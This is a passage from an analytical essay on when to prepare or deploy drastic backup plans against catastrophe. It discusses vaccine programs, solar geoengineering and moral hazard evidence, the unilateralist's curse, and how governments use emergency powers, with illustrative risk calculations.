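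The deaths from the vaccine were not a decisive reason to wait either. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg put them at about one for every two million people vaccinated, or about 107 if everyone had taken it. With a 2% chance of a pandemic, vaccinating early would save lives on balance if it saved at least 5,300 more people in a pandemic than a stockpile could. Sencer's memorandum put American deaths in 1918 at 450,000. By this measure the plan was mild enough that using it early was defensible, as Sencer and Millar still maintain. They hold that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they also call the decision to begin vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate".

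But officials learned that death rate only by vaccinating tens of millions of people. A count of deaths also leaves out that the CDC lost much of its reputation for good judgement, which it would need the next time it raised an alarm. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have made the vaccine at once but started injections only on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of an agreed size. New York City's officials did something similar when they accepted the money, drew up plans, and put off aggressive action until signs of a pandemic appeared.

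Ford had no written trigger that would have made the quiet summer of 1976 a reason to hold back, so he had no grounds to change course as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible.

### The smallpox stockpile

A generation later, the United States prepared differently for smallpox, stockpiling about 300 million doses of vaccine but vaccinating very few people. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, routine vaccination had ended in 1972 because the vaccine's side effects had become a greater risk than the disease, which had almost disappeared. By late March 2003, about 26,000 civilians had received the vaccine under the new program.

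This restraint was partly unintended. The government had planned to vaccinate about half a million hospital workers, but many worried about side effects. The stockpile made their reluctance less dangerous, because those who declined could still get the vaccine if the disease appeared.

Bozzette and colleagues (2003) calculated how likely an attack must be to justify vaccinating people beforehand. In their model, vaccinating hospital workers in advance would cause about 25 deaths nationwide, and vaccinating the public as well would raise the total to 482. A smaller attack on an airport would kill 2,735 people and a larger one 54,729. For an attack on a single building, vaccinating hospital workers in advance would save lives on balance only if the chance of such an attack exceeded 22%.

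By their figures, even if vaccinating the public prevented every death from the larger airport attack, the attack would need a probability of at least 0.9% (482 divided by 54,729) for the policy to save lives on balance. For the smaller attack, the minimum is about 18%. The true thresholds are higher, because no vaccination campaign would prevent every death. Meltzer set a similar test for an individual health worker, who should accept the vaccine in advance only if the chance of an attack causing 1,000 initial cases were above 1 in 1,000 and the worker's own risk of contact with a patient were above 1 in 100.

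Lead time and the danger of the vaccine explain much of the difference from 1976, and both made holding back more sensible with smallpox. Smallpox vaccine can still protect people shortly after they are exposed to the virus, so doses in a warehouse may arrive in time. The flu vaccine needed two weeks to work, and flu makes people ill within days. Smallpox vaccine was also deadlier: even if the 482 deaths were spread over the entire population, the death rate would be more than three times that of 1976.

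### Why a plan against extinction is a harder case

Both vaccination programs let officials start with a few people and stop if they found harm. In 1976 they had vaccinated 40 million people when they found the side effect and suspended the program. Perhaps twenty people died of the side effect. A plan that acts on the whole atmosphere would affect everyone at once, so officials could not learn from its effects on a smaller group first.

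Flu and smallpox also leave time to recognize that holding back was a mistake. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that nobody can confirm the return of a 1918 virus until it has killed some people. With a threat to everyone, it may be too late for the plan to work by the time the first people die.

Vaccine is also very safe to store. The smallpox stockpile could cover the whole population because a fire or theft at the warehouse would have done little harm beyond the financial loss. A government that stockpiled nuclear devices against asteroids in the same way would take on a danger that the vaccine never posed, and it would gain almost nothing by having them ready for a threat with decades of warning.

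## Whether a backup weakens prevention: solar geoengineering

The calculations so far have assumed that preparing a plan leaves the threat unchanged. Storing smallpox vaccine does not make an attack more likely, nor does storing a spacecraft make an asteroid impact more likely. Climate change may be an exception, because people cause it and could do more to prevent it. If they expect a backup to rescue them, they may cut their greenhouse gas emissions more slowly, which makes the emergency more likely. This effect is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance: an owner whose house is insured against fire may take less care to prevent one.

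Stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering (also called solar radiation modification), is the most debated climate backup. It would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. This would cool the planet, but carbon dioxide would keep building up and the oceans would keep acidifying. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), people typically describe geoengineering as an emergency measure that provides "breathing space" for faster emission cuts.

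### Crutzen's escape route

For decades most experts thought that deliberately altering the climate was a bad idea. The debate reopened when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay on the subject. Stafford (2006) reported in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* that Crutzen said "desperation" at the lack of international action had driven him to explore the idea.

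*Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) starts from a dilemma about air pollution. Particles from burning fossil fuels contribute to more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but they also reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming. Cleaning the air therefore saves lives but adds to warming. Crutzen writes that the best answer by far is to emit less greenhouse gas, but that attempts to do so had been "grossly unsuccessful". Stabilizing carbon dioxide levels would have required cutting emissions by 60–80%, but they had just risen by 2% in a year.

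The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had already shown that the method could work. It put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C in the following year. Particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere, so a few percent of the sulphur that people already emit would be enough to replace the cooling lost through cleaner air. Crutzen estimated that this would cost $25–50 billion a year. He discussed damage to the ozone layer as a possible side effect and warned that there could be others nobody had foreseen, just as nobody had foreseen the ozone hole.

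Crutzen proposed a saving throw, though he did not call it that. Scientists would start with computer models and, if the results were good, go on to small tests in the atmosphere. The method would then be available as an "escape route" if the planet warmed by more than 2°C, or by more than 0.2°C per decade. It would begin to work within about half a year. Crutzen wanted it used only if it had proven net advantages. He also insisted that nobody should cite it to justify inadequate climate policies, but he offered no way to prevent this.

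### What weaker prevention would cost

In the running example, holding a stockpiled plan with a faulty warning gave a total risk of 6.1%, assuming a 20% chance that the threat turns out to be high. If the backup weakens prevention and raises this chance to 30%, total risk rises to 7.7%, which is still lower than the risk from acting now (10%) or never preparing (11.2%). The chance would have to pass 44% before acting now became the better choice, and about 52% before people would have been better off without the plan.

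The extra 1.6 points are still about three times the risk that the stockpile itself adds through accident, theft or misuse. They also assume that the plan is ready when the warning comes, but people may start to rely on a backup long before it exists. The last column below assumes that any preparation at all, even a paper study, raises the chance of the high case to 30%:

| Degree of preparation | Total risk if prevention stays the same | Total risk if prevention weakens |
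|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Paper study | 10.7% | 15.2% |
| Research | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Tested prototype | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| Stockpile | 6.1% | 7.7% |

A plan that has only been studied on paper is much worse than no plan if people mistake it for a working backup, because they give up prevention in exchange for something that will probably not be ready. The plan would have to be ready in a little over half of cases to make up for the lost prevention. Solar geoengineering is still at the research stage, so a large moral hazard now would be a good reason to stop the research.

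If a backup really makes a threat less dangerous, it may be reasonable to spend a little less on preventing it, just as a town with a good fire brigade can allow taller buildings. But with climate change, the people who save money by delaying prevention are mostly not the ones who would live through the emergency.

### "Arming the future"

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made this separation central to his criticism of Crutzen. In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, Gardiner (2010) reconstructs the case for research as follows. Cutting emissions is the best policy, but there has been little progress and little reason to expect more. People may therefore someday have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which is the less bad of the two. They will be able to choose geoengineering only if research starts soon, so research should start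 now.

Gardiner objects that this argument treats the chance of the nightmare as fixed, although research could encourage the delay that brings it about. He also objects that it relies on the urgency of an emergency that has not happened yet. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without asking how it got there, but someone planning for such accidents can build a wall around the pond. Governments could likewise fund a crash program to make clean energy very cheap. They could also stockpile solar panels or prepare to take in refugees to help the victims of a future emergency. The argument for research includes no comparison of geoengineering with these options.

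Gardiner also thinks that preparing for an emergency is morally different from preparing for one that we are causing through our own failure. People who put others in danger normally owe them more than a harmful way out. They should help find better alternatives and pay compensation. He even suggests that, if the threat is extreme, the present generation might have to try risky geoengineering on itself instead of leaving it to its descendants.

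He applies the reasoning to a family to show how suspicious it can look. Climate chaos might one day force the family to choose between starving and fighting for survival, and fighting is the lesser evil. On this reasoning, the parents should take their children out of school now and train them for combat. Most people would call this an evasion of responsibility, since the parents could be working to prevent the chaos.

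Even a justified lesser evil can wrong the people it harms. Cooling the planet would change rainfall and temperature differently in different regions, so a decision to do it could harm people whom the warming would have spared. The people who decide may suffer too. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children will live. Gardiner argues that a person can make the best available choice in such a situation and still have her life permanently marred by it. Forcing future people into such a choice may therefore be a serious wrong in itself, even if they choose well.

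These objections are very strong against a government that funds research instead of cutting emissions, but weaker against one that does both. Leaving descendants ignorant of a possible remedy does not lessen the wrong of leaving them a dangerous climate. The family example works because the parents give up everything else, and few people would object if they kept some extra food in the cellar. But Gardiner is right that research does not fulfil a generation's obligations to its descendants, and anyone who uses his opponents' argument should accept the other obligations too.

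Other philosophers have taken up the lesser-evil argument. Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, describes a presumption in environmental ethics strong enough to make geoengineering almost unthinkable. He considers the lesser evil as one of two grounds for suspending that presumption. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, answers Gardiner with a conditional defence of geoengineering.

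Supporters of research also say that opposing it is dangerous. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that opposition to research increases the risks of both climate change and the intervention itself. The second part of this claim depends on what governments would do in a crisis. A frightened government might use the method even if nobody had studied it, and it would then know less about the side effects.

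### What the experiments found

Whether knowing about a backup makes people neglect prevention is partly an empirical question. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested it on 2,284 Americans. They advertised the study as one about current topics to hide its purpose. One group read a short text about solar geoengineering, a second read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third read about racism. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence of their earnings from the study to a climate charity, or click on a link to a climate petition. They also answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans.

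| Outcome | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

The geoengineering text had no statistically significant effects. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out changes of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the charity and more than 0.21 points in support for the tax, but not smaller changes. The sample was also better educated than the population, and reading a few paragraphs once is very different from being exposed to years of political debate.

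The earlier experiments they summarize had conflicting results. One found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, while another found that Germans became more willing to pay for cuts. A third found greater support for a carbon tax, and a fourth found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. In a game about a climate disaster, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, though those acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to.

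The negative result may be due to the wording. According to SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, an overview from a website about solar geoengineering, that experiment found the effect only when the text called geoengineering a "great solution" that left little more to do. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* reports a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, which found almost no change in support for an environmental organization except with extreme messengers and framings. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, also found no average decline in support for emission cuts.

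A balanced account of the technology therefore seems to do little harm, but a company that wants to sell more oil has no reason to give one.

Surveys also leave out how people respond to one another. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play a game for money in groups of three. Each round, players received 100 units and could invest some in mitigation, which protected the whole group. In one version, they could then also cool the planet for free. Everyone got the highest level of cooling that any player chose, although players wanted different amounts and too much was as unwelcome as too little.

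In the first five rounds, before anyone could use geoengineering, both groups invested about 48 units in mitigation on average. After that, players without the option invested 32.6 units and players with it invested 41.0. Moral hazard would have made the second figure lower. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared excessive cooling by someone else and invested in mitigation to reduce the need for it. Groups with the option did end up with about 25% more cooling than was best for them.

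If a backup frightens people into trying harder at prevention, it reduces total risk both by making the danger less likely and by being available if prevention fails. In the running example, lowering the chance of the high case from 20% to 15% would reduce the total risk with the plan held ready from 6.1% to 5.3%.

This effect may not last as the technology improves. *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) reports a later experiment that varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally mitigated more when geoengineering was available, but their mitigation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and less uncertain. Those who stood to gain most from it tended to mitigate less, while those who were vulnerable to it mitigated more.

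The 2026 result matters more for a saving throw than the average effect, because research is supposed to make the plan more effective and more certain. A crude and dangerous backup may alarm people, who may then relax once scientists have improved it. Experiments on today's untested idea could therefore underestimate the moral hazard of a finished plan. But a finished plan is also much more likely to work, and in the running example a stockpile can make up for a large loss of prevention.

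### Those who profit from delay

Even perfect knowledge of public opinion would not show whether solar geoengineering weakens efforts to cut emissions, because individual citizens do not set emission targets. The political scientist Olaf Corry (2025) made this objection in a comment on *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, a study by Antoan and colleagues. He called it "a huge leap" to conclude that moral hazard should not discourage research. That conclusion assumes that the public's view is a key factor in whether governments cut emissions, which he doubts.

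No experiment has tested an oil company or a finance ministry, so the best evidence about them is indirect. In the 1990s, some people worried that talk of adapting to climate change, for example with sea walls, would weaken efforts to prevent it. Some later had similar worries about removing carbon dioxide from the air. SRM360 reports that opponents of strict emission cuts did promote both as alternatives, and thinks it reasonable to expect the same with solar geoengineering. Nobody knows how much faster emissions would have fallen without that promotion. But SRM360 finds that so far few people have openly argued that cuts should be delayed because geoengineering is cheaper.

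Some commentators are more certain. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that "crowding out" is a better name than moral hazard, but calls the effect "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will exploit it. In *The changing shape of climate technofixes*, Low (2026) observes that many promoters of speculative climate technologies are also making the climate crisis worse.

People who take part in climate negotiations share the concern. *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry, 2024) reports a survey of 871 delegates to two United Nations climate summits. Among official country delegates, 54% supported more research and 45% supported using aerosol injection in a climate emergency. Among observers, mainly from non-governmental and international organizations, the figures were 36% and 28%. Of those who opposed emergency use, 68% thought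 it would crowd out emission cuts. Only about 4% of those invited took part, so the percentages may not represent all delegates.

Specialists don't agree either. SRM360's *Emissions survey*, an informal poll of 29 experts in November 2025, asked how much solar geoengineering would delay progress on emission cuts. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, the experts differed on whether it would slow progress or speed it up. So for companies and governments, the rise from 20% to 30% in the running example could be too high or too low, and no existing study is enough to correct it.

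### Would the emergency be visible in time?

Crutzen's triggers are numbers that anybody can check, but they do not identify an emergency. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* projects that warming will peak at about 3.1°C this century under current policies, so the 2°C trigger would be reached without any change in what governments do. If people expect a trigger to be reached, the plan is no longer for an unlikely case, and they should ask whether starting earlier would be safer. The rate of warming is harder to use as a trigger, because temperatures vary from year to year and a trend takes a long time to confirm.

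Another possible trigger is an approaching tipping point, beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, changes in a way that is hard to reverse. This would be a better reason to use a drastic plan, but it is harder to recognize in time. In 2006, Crutzen's list of worrying signs included a reported 30% slowdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation over fifty years. Officials who had agreed to act on such a report would have had to decide whether the current was about to collapse or was only fluctuating. More years of measurement would help, but the current might pass its tipping point in the meantime.

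Simulations by Pflüger and colleagues suggest that cooling the planet afterwards might not bring the current back. If people wait for clear evidence of tipping before they carry out the plan, they could therefore take on all of its dangers after most of its benefit has gone.

Emergency cooling makes more sense against harms that depend closely on surface temperature. Baum describes an extreme case, in which heat and humidity together exceed a "wet bulb" temperature of 35°C. People can then no longer cool themselves by sweating, and without air conditioning they die. Under some warming scenarios, much of the world's land would sometimes pass this limit. Weather stations would detect such heat at once, and cooling the surface should reduce it.

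To prevent tipping points, however, people would probably have to start solar geoengineering before an emergency. Some supporters of research propose "peak-shaving", or moderate cooling for a limited time while emissions fall. This might work better than an emergency program, but it is no longer a saving throw, and it needs to be compared with the other policies as a decision to act early.

### The danger of stopping

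Crutzen saw it as an advantage that the program could be stopped at short notice, with the atmosphere returning to its earlier state within a few years. This is true of a program that has just begun. But if greenhouse gases keep building up for decades during the program, stopping it brings on all the warming that the particles were preventing. According to the University of Exeter, temperatures could then rise by 1–2°C within a couple of decades. Researchers call this sudden warming termination shock.

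Gardiner notes that warming this fast would probably be worse than the original warming, so people would in effect have to continue the program indefinitely. The Royal Society says that a coordinated program would need a commitment lasting decades or even centuries. A government that starts one in an emergency therefore commits many later governments to continuing it.

The threat of sudden warming gives people a strong reason to continue the program. Baum writes that in normal times they would have to be incompetent or malicious to stop. But if a war or pandemic interrupted the program, the temperature would jump while the survivors were struggling with the first disaster. Farmers would not know which crops would grow in their region from one period to the next. Baum calls this a "double catastrophe" and thinks it could cause human extinction.

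Several precautions would make such an outcome less likely. Because the particles stay up for at least a year or so, a break of a few weeks would do little damage. If several countries kept spare equipment, any one of them could resume the work after an accident or attack elsewhere. A full shock would then require a disaster that stopped all of them for longer than the particles last, or a decision by all of them to stop. The world could also phase the program out slowly as greenhouse gases declined. These precautions make termination shock a much weaker objection to a well-run program that many countries support, but they would fail if civilization collapsed, which is Baum's worst case.

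The shock is larger when the particles are offsetting more warming, so emission cuts are needed to keep the backup safe enough to use. By weakening prevention, moral hazard can therefore make the plan more dangerous as well as more necessary. Suppose that weaker prevention raises the chance of the high case to 30% and also doubles the plan's own risk, from 10% to 20%. The total risk of holding the plan is then 10.8%, almost as high as the 11.2% for never preparing it.

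One economic model supports this conclusion. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* finds that solar geoengineering is beneficial only with strong worldwide mitigation, an extremely low risk of failure, and a gradual phase-out. These conditions are harder to meet because of the same failures of government that make solar geoengineering attractive.

### A ban or more research

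Some critics want governments to rule the method out. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering*, propose an international non-use agreement. Member countries would not fund the technology's development or grant patents for it, and they would ban outdoor experiments. They would promise not to use it even if others developed it, and they would oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies, including in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessments. General research on the climate and atmosphere would continue.

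Biermann and colleagues worry that energy companies and oil-producing countries would use the prospect of geoengineering to delay emission cuts, but they mainly argue that no existing institution could govern it fairly. The poorest countries are the most vulnerable to its side effects and would need a real veto, which the countries able to develop the technology are unlikely to give them. In *Solar radiation modification*, Climate Analytics goes further and says that no just and safe framework for governing geoengineering can exist.

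A ban means never preparing the plan. In the running example, this leaves total risk 3.5 points higher than a stockpile would, even if the stockpile weakens prevention. But a ban is better than a paper study or an unfinished research program that weakens prevention by the same amount. Someone who expects research to continue for decades without producing a usable plan, while politicians cite it as a reason to wait, should favour the ban. The experiments are some evidence that the public would not treat research as a reason to wait, but they are much weaker evidence about politicians.

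The example also assumes that whoever holds the plan follows the agreed trigger, and Biermann and colleagues deny that the present international system could ensure this. If they are right, the figures for a stockpile are too optimistic. But their own proposal would bind only the countries that signed it, and a government desperate enough to use geoengineering might well not have signed. They answer that even a partial agreement would discourage universities, foundations and companies from developing the technology.

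So far neither side has won. In 2021, the US National Academies recommended spending $100–200 million on research over five years. The same year, Harvard scientists had to give up a planned test over Sweden after Indigenous people and environmentalists opposed it. More recently, two public funders, the Natural Environment Research Council and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, have put the United Kingdom at the forefront of research, according to the Royal Society.

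A private company, Make Sunsets, has launched balloons and sells "cooling credits" without waiting for an agreed trigger. SRM360's *Cooling Credits* describes the credits as a possible route to more small-scale use of the technology. The cooling from such launches is tiny, but SRM360 warns that the credits could undermine efforts to deal with greenhouse gases, and that a backlash could make international cooperation on research harder. The credits create a moral hazard directly, because a buyer pays for temporary cooling in place of a lasting cut in emissions.

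Governments may also want the technology for reasons unrelated to a climate emergency. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026) describes a report by the American Council for Capital Formation that urges the United States to lead research on national security grounds, in case adversaries such as China advance first. The digest also notes that the United Nations human rights office has asked for evidence on the benefits and risks of geoengineering. If countries develop the method mainly because they fear a rival will, each may have its own backup and its own idea of when to use it.

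## Who may give the order, and how it is withheld or withdrawn

If several countries each develop a way to cool the planet, the one most willing to use it decides for all the others. The calculations so far are based on a single decision-maker who follows the agreed trigger. In practice, several parties with different fears may be able to carry out the plan, and even a single party may ignore the trigger.

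### When any holder can act alone

Suppose ten governments each hold the plan, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the time has come. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one of them acts. With twenty governments, the chance is about 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each actor in their model wants to go ahead only if the result would be good for everyone, and estimates its value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The average estimate would be a good guide, but any one actor can go ahead alone, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead wrongly about 16% of the time,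 and at least one member of a group of four does so about half the time.

Their clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Real governments read many of the same reports, so their errors would partly coincide. If the errors coincided completely, the chance that at least one of ten governments would act wrongly would be 5%, the same as for a single government, instead of 40%.

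Having more holders also makes it less likely that everyone misses a real threat. In the running example, suppose each government has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a high threat, all independently. These figures include the 0.5% hazard during the wait but no holding risk:

| Who can order the plan | Needless use if the threat is low | Failure to act if the threat is high | Total risk |
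|---|---|---|---|
| One government, the only holder | 5% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Any one of ten | 40% | Almost 0% | 6.2% |
| Any six of ten together | Almost 0% | 3% | 3.5% |
| All ten together | Almost 0% | 89% | 10.4% |

If any of the ten governments can act alone, the added risk of using the plan needlessly outweighs the reduced risk of failing to use it when it is needed. Ten separate stockpiles would also be more dangerous to hold than one. At 0.5 percentage points each, they would raise the total risk to almost 11%, close to the 11.2% for never preparing the plan. But requiring all ten to agree is nearly as bad, because a single mistaken government can block a plan that everyone needs. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, citing the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

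### Remedies and the time they take

The holders could remedy this by sharing their evidence and talking, but that uses up lead time, and they may not know who the others are. If knowledge of the method is dangerous, telling others about it may cause the harm that everyone wants to avoid. Even after sharing their evidence, well-informed people often still disagree.

An actor can instead allow for the curse without talking to anyone, by recognizing that if it were the only one who wanted to act, its estimate of the action's value would probably be too high. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least 1. This method causes no delay, but everyone has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally cautious.

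The holders can also leave the decision to a law, a single person or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. That delay was acceptable for research but would be too long for a plan with six months' warning.

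In the running example, a vote by the ten governments is better than letting one of them decide, unless the vote delays the plan too long in more than about a fifth of high cases. The holders should therefore settle the voting procedure before any warning comes.

They also have to settle who votes. A vote among the holders alone favours using the plan, because governments that thought it a bad idea may never have built it. People whom the plan could harm also have a claim to vote. Some governments may want to vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the others might fairly exclude such a government. The prospect of exclusion would give governments a reason to accept the outcome, but it would not stop one determined to act.

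*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is harmful overall, noting that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The objection is weaker for drastic plans in any case, because a society can try many unpopular ideas and keep the good ones only if it survives the bad ones.

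### Different dangers, different thresholds

Two governments can agree on every fact and still want to act at different times, because they face different dangers. In the timing model, research cuts the plan's risk by 10% a year and humanity faces a hazard of 0.1% a year, so humanity should wait until the plan's risk falls to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would act when the plan's risk is still about 9%.

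Because of this difference, making the plan safer can increase the risk to humanity. Suppose engineers reduce the plan's risk from 12% to 8%. The threatened government would have held back at 12%, but at 8% it acts, exposing everyone on Earth to that risk. If it had waited about 21 more years, humanity's total risk would have been only about 3%.

The improvement does less harm if research would have continued anyway. If research cut the plan's risk by 10% a year, the risk would have fallen from 12% to 9% in under three years, and the government would then have acted on a slightly more dangerous plan. The improvement does serious harm mainly if those three years would have given the government's crisis time to pass or other countries time to agree on joint control.

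Keeping safety research secret is therefore a doubtful remedy, since a government that acts anyway will have a worse plan. Making the government feel safer may be better. If a security guarantee lowered its yearly danger from 1% to 0.3%, it would wait until the plan's risk had fallen to about 3%.

### A trigger that nobody obeys

A leader may also see that the trigger has been met and not give the order. Some hesitation is reasonable, because one in three alarms is false in the running example. But the agreed threshold already allows for false alarms, so a leader who asks for another study may in effect be raising the threshold without saying so.

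If leaders ignore half of all alarms, the total risk with a stockpile rises from 6.1% to about 8.9%. If they ignore all of them, the total risk is 11.7%, slightly higher than with no plan, because the stockpile itself still adds risk. If the unused plan also weakens prevention and raises the chance of a high threat from 20% to 30%, the total risk reaches about 16.5%.

Bostrom (2019) explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* why countries might fail to act together even in great danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Countries need time to negotiate an agreement and build the institutions that carry it out. By the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom thinks that several spectacular warning shots could persuade people to take extreme measures,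 but that without such clear evidence they may never become willing to act.

A binding rule could prevent this kind of delay by requiring the order whenever the trigger appears. Suppose, however, that the trigger is two confirmed cases of the disease, and a laboratory confirms two but finds the next day that its test kits were contaminated. The health ministry should not then have to release a dangerous vaccine. But officials with complete discretion can find a reason to ignore any evidence.

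One compromise is for the trigger to require a decision rather than action. A named body would have to vote within a fixed number of days and publish its reasons, whichever way it decides. Steps that do little harm, such as calling up staff and moving vaccine to clinics, could begin automatically while the body deliberates.

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) would allow emergency powers against terrorism only after an actual attack. He rejects "clear and present danger" as a trigger because security services always describe threats as serious, so politicians could almost always cite a report that justified an emergency. Requiring an attack works for a country that can survive the first one, but a plan against extinction has to rely on a prediction, so it matters more who interprets the evidence. Ackerman doubts that any wording can restrain a president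 unless somebody else shares the decision, because the president's lawyers can stretch any text.

### How governments have used emergency powers

Emergency powers resemble a saving throw in that governments hold them in reserve and may do serious harm by using them. In a state of emergency, the government can usually bypass parliament and suspend some civil rights. According to *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, nine out of ten constitutions provide for this, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. Researchers therefore have hundreds of cases to study.

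The oldest model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. The Senate could propose a dictator, and one or both consuls, the ordinary heads of government, would appoint one. A consul could not choose himself, so he had strong reason to resist the appointment unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months and could not renew the term. Ackerman reports that Rome named about ninety dictators over three hundred years and that none broke this limit.

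He would keep a modern leader in office during a crisis and let the government act alone for a week, or two if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. A government that expects to need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers cautiously.

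The opposition would also hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, a committee led by the opposition would investigate how the government had used its powers and publish a report within a year.

South Africa has a simpler version, in which later extensions need a 60% vote. Ackerman points out that this is a weak check if one party dominates. When he wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency without any other party's votes. In a shorter article for The American Prospect, he said he was not committed to his exact percentages and intervals.

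Cole (2004) replies in *The Priority of Morality* that rising majorities might well end emergencies on time but do not settle which powers a government should have in the meantime. This gap is even larger for a saving throw, because a legislature can refuse to renew detention without trial after two months but cannot take back a plan that has already changed the whole world. If the first order is irreversible, the strict test has to come before it, when time is shortest.

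Many governments break their own rules on emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers, or kept it going beyond the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because each additional requirement is another rule that a hurried government can break.

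In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that, contrary to the usual pattern, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during 2020 and 2021. Constitutions that gave governments more freedom in an emergency also made unlawful behaviour more likely, and so, surprisingly, did a better rule of law. A government's good record in normal times is therefore a poor guarantee that it will follow its trigger in a crisis.

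Making emergencies harder to declare has mixed effects. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring one is easy, but not after political turmoil. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022), a study of the first wave of the pandemic, also found that many governments treated executive decrees as a substitute for a formal emergency. A strict procedure is of little use if a leader can achieve the same result without declaring an emergency.

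Extra powers do not seem to have saved lives either. Across up to 122 countries that suffered natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. But this was largely true whether or not the government declared an emergency, so it is weak evidence that using the powers caused the extra deaths.

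The longer-term danger is to democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of the increase may be due to the crises that led to the emergencies, or to leaders who already wanted more power. Turkey's president declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and changed the constitution to strengthen his office.

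These figures probably exaggerate the danger of misuse for some drastic plans. A leader who declares an emergency gains power over opponents, while one who releases a risky vaccine gains very little. But the figures apply closely to plans that work by giving leaders power over people.

### Surveillance kept on standby

Bostrom discusses such a plan. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He imagines a discovery that lets almost anyone destroy a city with ordinary materials. If even one person in a million wanted to do so, civilization could not survive for long.

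To stop every such person, a government might need to watch everybody. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", each citizen wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers watch the recordings it flags. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

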